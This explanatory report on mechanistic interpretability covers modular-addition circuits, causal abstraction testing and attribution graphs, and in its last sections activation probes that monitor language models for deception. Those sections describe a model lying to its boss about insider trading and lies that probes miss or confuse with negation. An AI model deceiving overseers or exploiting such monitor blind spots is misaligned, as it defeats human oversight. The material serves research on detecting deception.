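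In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) propose building locality into hardware. Their machines would send less information between parts and do more complicated work within each part, as brains do. This would push designers towards models with more localized functions. They point out that people can control a system without understanding it, as doctors do when they stimulate a small area of the brain to treat a patient. Their case for such hardware is mostly an analogy with simpler models, such as decision trees. They also cite an experiment in which penalizing long connections made small networks more modular with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

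## Telling apart two algorithms that use the same parts

Someone could know exactly where a network represents numbers and still be wrong about how it adds them. The best evidence for this comes from networks so small that researchers can run them on every possible input. These networks learn modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. For example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number, p, which is 12 for a clock.

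### Adding angles

Training often places the numbers on circles in the space of activations. The number a goes to the angle wa, so its coordinates are (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. On a clock dial (p = 12) with k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. With k = 5 they are 150° apart, so 1 is at 150°, 2 at 300° and 3 at 90°. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

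Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. At first it only memorized these pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get the other pairs right too. The researchers concluded that it had learned to add angles, a method later named the Clock:

1. The network looks up the sine and cosine of wa and wb.
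2. It multiplies and combines them to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, which all peak at the right answer and partly cancel for other values of c.

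Nanda and colleagues also examined the ten directions in the MLP's activations that the output depends on. The activations along each direction closely followed the sine or cosine of w(a + b) for one of the five frequencies, and that single wave explained 93% to 98% of their variation. Removing any of these frequencies from the output made the network worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70%.

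### Averaging points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give both numbers the same weight, which makes multiplying them harder. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and got every pair right. The network with ordinary attention seemed to use the Clock, but the other averaged the two points, a method the researchers named the Pizza.

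The midpoint of two points on a circle is inside the circle, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart they are. Let m be the average of the two angles and d half their difference, so that the points are at m + d and m − d. Their horizontal coordinates are:

cos(m + d) = cos m cos d − sin m sin d

cos(m − d) = cos m cos d + sin m sin d

The average of these is cos d cos m, and the average of the vertical coordinates is likewise cos d sin m. So the midpoint is the point on the circle at angle m, multiplied by cos d. Since m = w(a + b)/2 and d = w(a − b)/2, the midpoint's direction depends on the sum a + b, and the shrinkage factor cos d depends on the difference a − b.

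On a clock dial, the midpoint of 2 and 4 is in the direction of 3, at 87% of the distance from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 1 and 5 is in the same direction, at 50%. The midpoint of 8 and 10 is in the direction of 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoints are all on the line between 3 and 9. To get the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, since twice 3 is 6 and twice 9 is 18, which is also 6 o'clock.

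An MLP can do this approximately using absolute values, because |cos m| − |sin m| is close to cos 2m. The score for an answer c is then:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the size of the shrinkage factor. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input, but did not work out how its neurons do it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later explained this step as a form of numerical integration, in which many neurons together approximate an integral.

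### Opposite points

The Pizza fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On the dial, 1 is at 30° and 7 is at 210°, so d is 90° in size, cos d is 0, and the midpoint is the centre. The midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9 are also the centre, although these pairs have different sums, so the answer can't be worked out from the midpoint. The Clock still works because it adds the angles, and 30° plus 210° is 240°, which is 8 o'clock.

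A circle with another frequency can help. With k = 2, the numbers are 60° apart, so 1 and 7 are both at 60°, and so is their midpoint. Doubling its angle gives 120°, where this circle has both 2 and 8. On a 12-hour dial, no other frequency can narrow this to one answer, because odd frequencies put 1 and 7 on opposite sides and even frequencies put 2 and 8 in the same place.

This problem disappears if p is an odd prime, such as 59. No two numbers are exactly opposite, and which pairs come close depends on the frequency. The three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the formula gives shrinkage factors with absolute values of 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34, so the first circle is almost useless for that pair but the other two still work. The network got 32.8% of pairs right with only one circle, 91.4% with its first three,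 and all of them with six. The Clock network got every pair right with only three.

### Measurements that separated them

A probe for the circles would have succeeded in both networks. Unlike the two digit systems at the start of this report, the networks also gave the same answers, because both were right about every pair. Zhong and colleagues instead used two measurements that should differ between the algorithms.

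Gradient symmetricity compares how the output responds to a small change in each number's position. The Pizza uses only the average of the two positions, so moving either number in the same direction has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of moving one number depends on where the other is.

Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the network's score for the right answer depends almost entirely on the difference between a and b, as the Pizza's shrinkage factor implies, and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters.

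| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| How circular the number positions are | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the Pizza network and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula 75%, which might have satisfied someone who had tried only the Clock formula. The Clock formula should explain about 81% of the variation even in a perfect Pizza network, because the two formulas differ only by the shrinkage factor. The 93% to 98% that Nanda and colleagues found is therefore some evidence against a pure Pizza in their network, but it is weaker than it would be if the Clock formula were expected to explain none of the variation in a Pizza network.

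When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to ordinary, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched later. Some networks appeared to combine the two algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clean circles.

### Whether they are really two algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that networks with ordinary attention use the Clock. They examined groups of neurons with the same frequency in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs to these neurons should have formed a ring. In both networks, the inputs formed a filled disc, as expected from averaging. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and neither of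 Zhong and colleagues' measurements always separated the two kinds.

This is good evidence against a pure Clock at that stage of the network, but the two kinds of network still differed considerably in gradient symmetricity. In networks with ordinary attention, a few neurons also received a signal that depended directly on a + b, which averaging alone cannot produce. These networks may mostly average but also do a little multiplication.

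*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same research group, proposes a more abstract description that covers both algorithms. In this description, each frequency gives more weight to a set of answers that are close together on its circle, and the network outputs the answer with the most combined weight. The group compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if an hour on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and no remainder when divided by 4, it must be 8. The group calculated that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p, and trained networks fitted this closely.

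The Clock and the Pizza may be two algorithms or two versions of one, depending on how much detail we include when we describe an algorithm. An abstract description that covers both is enough to explain why networks use several frequencies, but we need a more detailed description to predict which pairs of numbers will get weak scores.

One algorithm can also occupy very different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition with 256 neurons in the layer they studied. Ordinary training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When they gave every neuron a training signal of the same size, the computation spread over the equivalent of about 254. They found the same circle-based algorithm in both cases, although accuracy on new pairs of numbers fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The spread-out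 networks were more robust when the researchers deleted random neurons, so two networks can respond differently to ablation even if they use the same algorithm.

### The dispute over shuffles

Modular addition is a group, meaning a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group. Given two shuffles, a and b, a network can learn to output the single shuffle, ab, that has the same effect as doing both. Three teams studied small networks with one hidden layer that had learned this task, and each team explained them differently.

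Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalized the Clock. In their account, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the matrices for a and b, and compares the result with each possible answer c:

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the method becomes the Clock.

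A group has several sets of matrices, called representations. Chughtai and colleagues found that scores from two of them explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output. The network's embeddings also consisted almost entirely of these two representations, and the matrix for ab could be extracted from the MLP's activations. When they kept only the part of the output that the formula predicted, the loss fell by 70%.

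In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They proposed that the neurons check simpler facts, such as whether the two shuffles together move the top card to the bottom. One shuffle moves the top card to some position, and the other moves the card in some position to the bottom. The top card ends up at the bottom only if these positions match. A neuron adds a number for one position to the negative of the number for the other, so if the positions match, the numbers cancel and the neuron stays off. The 24 shuffles that move the top card to the bottom form a set called a coset. By ruling out enough cosets, the network can identify the right shuffle.

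Stander and colleagues found this kind of pattern in over 99% of neurons, across 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards. They predicted that reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution would stop the numbers from cancelling, and doing so reduced accuracy from almost 100% to zero. They also predicted that reversing both signs would do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The loss fell when they replaced the neurons' usual on-off rule with an absolute value, which lets a neuron respond to every mismatch instead of about half of them. Chughtai and colleagues' account does not predict this.

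They argued that cosets could also explain much of the earlier evidence. If a network counts how many cosets a possible answer shares with the right one, its output will correlate with the matrix formula even though it never multiplies matrices.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how the neurons would multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' description fitted many possible settings of the weights, including some that would work badly.

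Wu and colleagues found a structure that connects the two accounts. For one common representation, the network has learned five evenly spaced vectors, and the matrix for a shuffle rearranges these vectors just as the shuffle rearranges five cards. Each neuron handles one pair of vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. Another representation, with matrices of the same size, needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons. This difference explains why networks learn the first representation more often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues.

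To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every pair of shuffles. They tested the programs on 100 networks. The program based on cosets never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The program based on their own account guaranteed near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest, an average of 50.4%, and took about a third of the time needed to try every pair. For many of the networks with a 0% guarantee, they found specific ways in which the network departed from their description.

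A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, since the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not explain, and the results pointed in the same direction. The interventions that had convinced Stander and colleagues were therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than they had seemed.

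Wu and colleagues found both the representations and the cosets in every network they examined, so the observations about individual neurons have held up. There is little evidence that the networks literally multiply matrices. How the neurons combine is reasonably well established for about half of the networks. The matrix account is still influential, though, and *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends it to modular multiplication in which some numbers have no inverse.

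### Arithmetic in larger models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a generalized helix. A helix is a circle stretched along a line, so it can encode both a number's place in a repeating cycle and its size. Interventions showed that the helix matters for addition and subtraction, and to some extent for multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic. They propose that the models add with the Clock, combining the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They fitted helices to the outputs of attention heads and MLPs and to individual neurons, and tested this account with further interventions.

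The evidence that the models use a helix is stronger than the evidence that they use the Clock, because the Pizza also starts from circles. To support the Clock in particular, an experiment has to look for something the Pizza would not produce, such as scores that do not depend on the difference between the two numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies a similar standard to models that receive pictures of two numbers and draw their sum. It requires products that combine a wave from one number with a wave from the other, not just a periodic pattern somewhere in the network. It found the separate waves in the attention layer and the products in the next layer.

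Language models are also much harder to check. Zhong and colleagues could test all 3,481 pairs of numbers, but a language model's input can contain numbers of any length in any sentence, and the model may use different methods for different sums. The experiments on small networks show that circles are compatible with more than one algorithm, but not how often large models use each. They don't indicate which is more likely, because language models have ordinary attention, which favoured the Clock in those experiments, but are also far wider than the small networks, and width favoured the Pizza.

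## Testing a claimed algorithm

If a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them, then changing that partial sum should change the answer by the same amount. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a general test on this idea in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network receives three numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. A researcher thinks it adds the first two numbers, holds the result at some location L, and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and saves the activations at L. Then they run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite L with the saved activations. If the researcher is right, L now holds 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 1 + 2 = 3, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

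This is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with an exact prediction, because the researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks that the two outputs match. Other ideas about L predict other outputs:

| What L might hold | Output after swapping in L from 4, 5, 6 | Output after swapping in L from 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
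| The sum of the first two | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 15 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 18 |

An output of 12 in the first test would rule out three of the rivals, but the network might still be adding the last two numbers first. The second test would show whether it is. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the outputs to match for every pair of inputs, which here means a million swaps. They also require a similar test of the place that is supposed to hold the third number.

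If all the swaps work, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons, and that changing those neurons has the same effect as changing the variable. The algorithm can leave out most of the network's detail. For larger networks, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the share that produce the predicted output, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

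A probe might also find the third number at L, but that would count against the researcher's account only if the swaps showed that the network used the number there.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two networks that judge how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The sentences contained difficult combinations of words like "every", "no" and "not". One way to solve the task is to compare matching phrases in the two sentences and combine the results step by step. A network based on BERT got 88% of new examples right and partly followed this procedure. An older kind of network got only 46% right and showed no sign of following it.

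### Looking for variables in new directions

An algorithm's variables rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons in a trained network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers could not find groups of neurons that held the two intermediate results. But when they rotated the space of activations and swapped values along the new axes, the network behaved as the algorithm predicted.

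They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which uses training to look for directions where swaps have the predicted effect. Whether a network follows an algorithm therefore depends on how the researcher is allowed to translate activations into variables. Geiger and colleagues define implementing an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations, such as rotations.

They also discuss networks that almost match an algorithm. If a network follows the algorithm except for one pair of objects, a second algorithm that includes that exception will fit it perfectly. The simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, because it lets us call the network's behavior on that pair a mistake.

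### Dormant pathways

A search for a direction can succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how, using a network with three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so it always equals the input. Unit 1 is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. Unit 2 is dormant because it could affect the output but never varies.

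When the input is 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and when it is 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. These two units add up to 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch raises their total by 4, adding 2 to each. The units are now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output exactly as copying the input would, although normally only unit 3 carries the input to the output.

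Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Some attention heads send a signal about which name came first, and the name movers use it. Earlier researchers thought that an MLP between these heads and the name movers made no significant contribution, but distributed alignment search found a direction in it that seemed to carry the signal. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

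| Patch | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, the second row counts only what the name movers can read.)

If the MLP had carried the signal, patching all of it should have worked too, but this slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because they expect to find directions like the one in this MLP in most MLPs between two communicating parts of a model.

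Dormant pathways may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not located them. Makelov and colleagues showed that changing activations along one direction can often imitate a ROME edit. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the imitation almost completely stopped working.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which several of them had helped develop. They reject the word "illusion" and argue that activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so a direction the network uses may include some of this variation. They calculate that even unit 3 in the three-unit network fails the test, because removing the part of its direction that has no direct effect on the output reduces the patched output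 from 5 to 1.8.

This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because removing part of the direction also shortens it. If the remainder is scaled back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 again. But the same is true of the direction that combines units 1 and 2, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the three units would swap the roles of the two directions.

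Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The model normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right, but patching the MLP direction made it switch names only 4.2% of the time. In their own work on another model, interchange interventions succeeded about 85% of the time, and they would take 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect matters because several parts of the model contribute to the choice of name, and that three parts with effects this large would reliably reverse that choice.

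The result from patching the whole MLP is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on choosing a direction. Anyone who finds a direction by searching for one that changes the output should also try patching the whole component.

### Counting the explanations that fit

Even if every swap gives the predicted result, more than one explanation may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could list the possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

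They first looked for circuits, then tried to interpret them. They found 85 circuits that calculated XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. For each circuit, they counted the ways to label its neurons with logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such labelings, for a total of 45,543.

Then they worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 ways to match one of the algorithms to the neurons with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

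As the number of neurons in each hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are probably too low, because the search left out the largest circuits.

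Rival explanations can fit XOR unusually easily because it has only four combinations of inputs. Training the network to calculate several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. Some of the explanations also differ only in where they place the same algorithm. The problem is not limited to XOR, since Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody has counted all the explanations for a language model, and the counts from tiny networks can't be used to estimate that number.

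### When any algorithm fits any network

Rotations are a fairly strict kind of translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on how complicated the translation can be, any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on any network that does the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as finite texts can.
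- Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because the activations identify the input, a complicated enough translation can compute what the algorithm would do with it. After a swap, the translation can set the activations so that the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The translation itself then computes the algorithm, much as a large probe can memorize its labels. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are roughly true of ordinary language models, though some of the assumptions can fail.

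Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice. They tested Pythia models on sentences like the ones about John and Mary, with an algorithm that chooses a name based on the order of the names. A nonlinear translation reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights. It also worked well on two small trained models that had never learned the task, even though the theorem assumes that the network can do the task.

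Allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, restored much of the difference between trained and untrained models. Accuracy rose as the model learned the task and was nearly perfect only after full training. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, the intermediate results became harder to find in the third layer with linear translations, but seemed equally easy to find in every layer with nonlinear ones. Even the apparent location of these results therefore depended on the choice of translation.

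A network may represent some variables nonlinearly, and a linear search would miss them. Geiger and colleagues say no ordinary pretrained language model is known to use a nonlinear representation for a variable in an algorithm, although researchers have found such a representation in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model's accuracy on the task, so the translations may have computed part of the answer.

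Testing a translation on new inputs helps show whether it has only memorized its examples. If it has found a variable the network uses, it should still work. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. This check is not decisive either, because nonlinear translations did work on new examples in their other experiments. Comparison with randomized networks, described in the section on probes, is a useful second check.

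### Attribution graphs

An interchange intervention can only test an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 partly to find candidate algorithms. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. It takes the input to each MLP and uses a few active features to predict what that MLP and later ones will add to the residual stream. The researchers then run a prompt and draw a graph of the active features, with arrows showing how much each one contributes to later features and to the answer. Extra nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

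A simple localization lacks these arrows. But they describe a replacement for the model's MLPs, and the replacement may take different steps from the original.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a test of circuit tracing on a task that researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons that work together to promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire made an attribution graph for this one prompt, then varied the starting year to see what the most influential features did.

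The graph correctly showed information flowing from the last digits of 1711 to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Many of the features promoted large numbers, and finding them took much less work than the original experiments. But the details differed from the earlier account:

- The most influential feature for the answer "18" mostly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year. It could promote 62 for a war that began in 1790.
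- Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 1711.
- A third promoted small numbers and suppressed large ones, which is usually the opposite of what the task requires.
- A fourth promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was also active at the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may have something to do with opposites.

The feature for 1711 looks more like an entry in a table than part of a general rule. GPT-2 might use many special cases, or the transcoder might have split one rule into many features because it was trained to use few at a time. The graph can't show which is right. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, which would favour features specific to 1711, and examined each feature's effect on the answer separately, although the features work together.

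So the graph identified relevant parts but recovered the known mechanism only roughly. A natural next step would be to copy the features from a run on 1711 into a run on 1790 and predict which years the model would then favour. The predictions might differ depending on whether the model uses a rule for "later than the starting year" or a collection of special cases.

### Two standards for claims

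Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make claims that are stronger than their evidence. They distinguish three kinds of question, following Judea Pearl's work on causation, and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

1. **Association.** Do the activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses? If so, a probe can read refusal there, but the layer may not compute it.
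2. **Intervention.** Does changing the activations make the model refuse? If so, the change works on the prompts the researchers tested. They have not shown that they have found *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
3. **Counterfactual.** When a particular jailbreak succeeded, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? An answer applies only to that run, unless there is a model of the wider mechanism to extend it.

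Evidence that answers one kind of question doesn't necessarily answer another. For example, ablating a circuit shows that it affects a behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that it is the only circuit that could explain the behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to say which explanations their experiments can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will.

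A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about an activation by running the same prompt again with only that activation changed. The view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled data therefore seems too pessimistic about activations. It is more reasonable for concepts. To claim that a model would have refused if it had represented a request as harmful, a researcher has to know that the intervention changed only that representation. This requires examples in which harmfulness varies independently of things like topic and tone.

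Hu and colleagues instead divide claims about a part of the network into three kinds: causal relevance (the part matters), causal role (what it does) and organization (how the parts work together). To establish a role, they recommend stating the operation that the part performs, then predicting which later activations an intervention should change, when it should change them, and which it should leave unchanged. To establish organization, they recommend intervening on particular connections and measuring the intermediate quantities.

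Applied to refusal, the two standards line up like this:

| Claim | Joshi and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can predict refusal from this layer | Association | Represented information |
| Changing this direction makes the model refuse | Intervention | Causal relevance |
| This direction holds the judgment that a request is harmful | Needs more than an intervention's effect on refusal | Causal role |
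| Earlier parts detect harm, this direction combines their signals, and later parts write the refusal | Needs more than an intervention's effect on refusal | Organization |
| This jailbreak would have failed if the direction had been more active | Counterfactual | No separate category |

Hu and colleagues' categories are more useful for deciding what to test next. For example, the swaps with three numbers are all interventions, but an output of 12 supports a different role for L than an output of 9 does. Joshi and colleagues are more explicit about which rival explanations remain. Neither standard specifies how many rival explanations a researcher has to rule out before claiming to know the algorithm.

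Hu and colleagues also recommend checking what stays the same when researchers retrain a network or change its size. They cite evidence that different parts can carry out much the same algorithm, and that separately trained sparse autoencoders find different features but cover similar spaces of activations. If so, an account of the algorithm may apply to many networks even if a list of parts applies to only one.

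### Explanations for a purpose

Some researchers take the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict and control the system well enough for a stated purpose, so it doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues consider this a reasonable response to their results. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They also note that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds. AI laboratories have recently moved in a similar direction.

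This view makes many disputes easier to settle, because people can check whether an explanation predicts what they need it to. If all 45,543 interpretations of the XOR circuits predicted the same result for an intervention someone wanted to make, it wouldn't matter which one they used.

But the purpose has to include the conditions in which people will use the system. Someone with only a practical interest still needs to know whether they have the adder or the table from the first section if they might enter 12 and 3, though not if they will only ever enter single digits. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point when they ask pragmatic researchers to say why success on a test should carry over to new situations. When two explanations disagree about a case that matters, it is best to test that case. If that would be too dangerous, or nobody can anticipate the case, researchers have to choose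 between the explanations using evidence about the algorithm.

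## Using an internal signal as a monitor

A monitor that reads a model's activations and sends suspicious transcripts to a human reviewer only has to predict problems. It can be useful even if what it measures doesn't help cause them, as with the haemoglobin A1C test for diabetes.

Someone still has to measure how often the monitor flags the behaviour when it occurs (its sensitivity), how often it flags transcripts without the behaviour, and how common the behaviour is in the data the monitor will be used on. These measurements may not hold under other conditions. For example, A1C, a blood test for diabetes, reads too low in people whose red blood cells die early, because sugar has had less time to attach to the haemoglobin inside them. Doctors can anticipate this exception because they know why the test works. If they knew only that A1C correlates with diabetes, they would have to find such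 exceptions by trial and error.

### Probes for deception

The best-known attempt to build such a monitor for deception is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another came from simple role-playing scenarios.

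They then tested the probes on more realistic situations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe one of these in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If the model trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives the model an opportunity to lie.

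Across the tests, the probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The Apollo researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

Later benchmarks included more kinds of lies. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in what they are about, such as a fact about the world or the model's own identity. The three detection methods tested, some of which used activations, consistently missed certain kinds of lies. They did worst on lies that nobody could have recognised from the transcript alone, where a monitor that reads activations would be most valuable.

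Linear probes also often stop working when statements change from affirmative to negated, according to evidence cited in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" activate similar neurons, so a probe may confuse lying with negation, and a high score on affirmative sentences would not reveal this.

### One right flag in a hundred

Suppose a company runs a deception probe with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate on a million transcripts, 100 of which are deceptive. The probe flags 95 deceptive transcripts and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right, despite a Bayes factor of 95. At five minutes per transcript, checking all 10,094 flags would take about 840 hours.

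On a benchmark in which half the transcripts were deceptive, 99% of the same probe's flags would be right. The probe is equally good in both cases, but deception is 5,000 times as common in the benchmark.

The company could send every flagged transcript to a second check. Suppose this check has the same two error rates as the probe, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's. The two Bayes factors would then multiply to give 9,025. The second check would flag about 90 of the 95 deceptive transcripts but only about 100 of the 9,999 honest ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be right. Reviewing the remaining transcripts would take 16 hours, but the company would now miss about ten deceptive transcripts instead of five.

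The improvement depends heavily on the two checks raising false alarms independently. Fiction about liars, for example, might set off both. The last row of the table shows the result if the second check repeats half of the probe's false alarms.

| Checks | Deceptive transcripts flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
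| Probe and an independent check | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Probe and a check that repeats half its false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

Running the same probe again would add no information, and a second probe trained on the same examples might share many of the first one's mistakes. A language model that reads the transcript uses different evidence, so its mistakes are more likely to differ from the probe's.

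### Monitors in production

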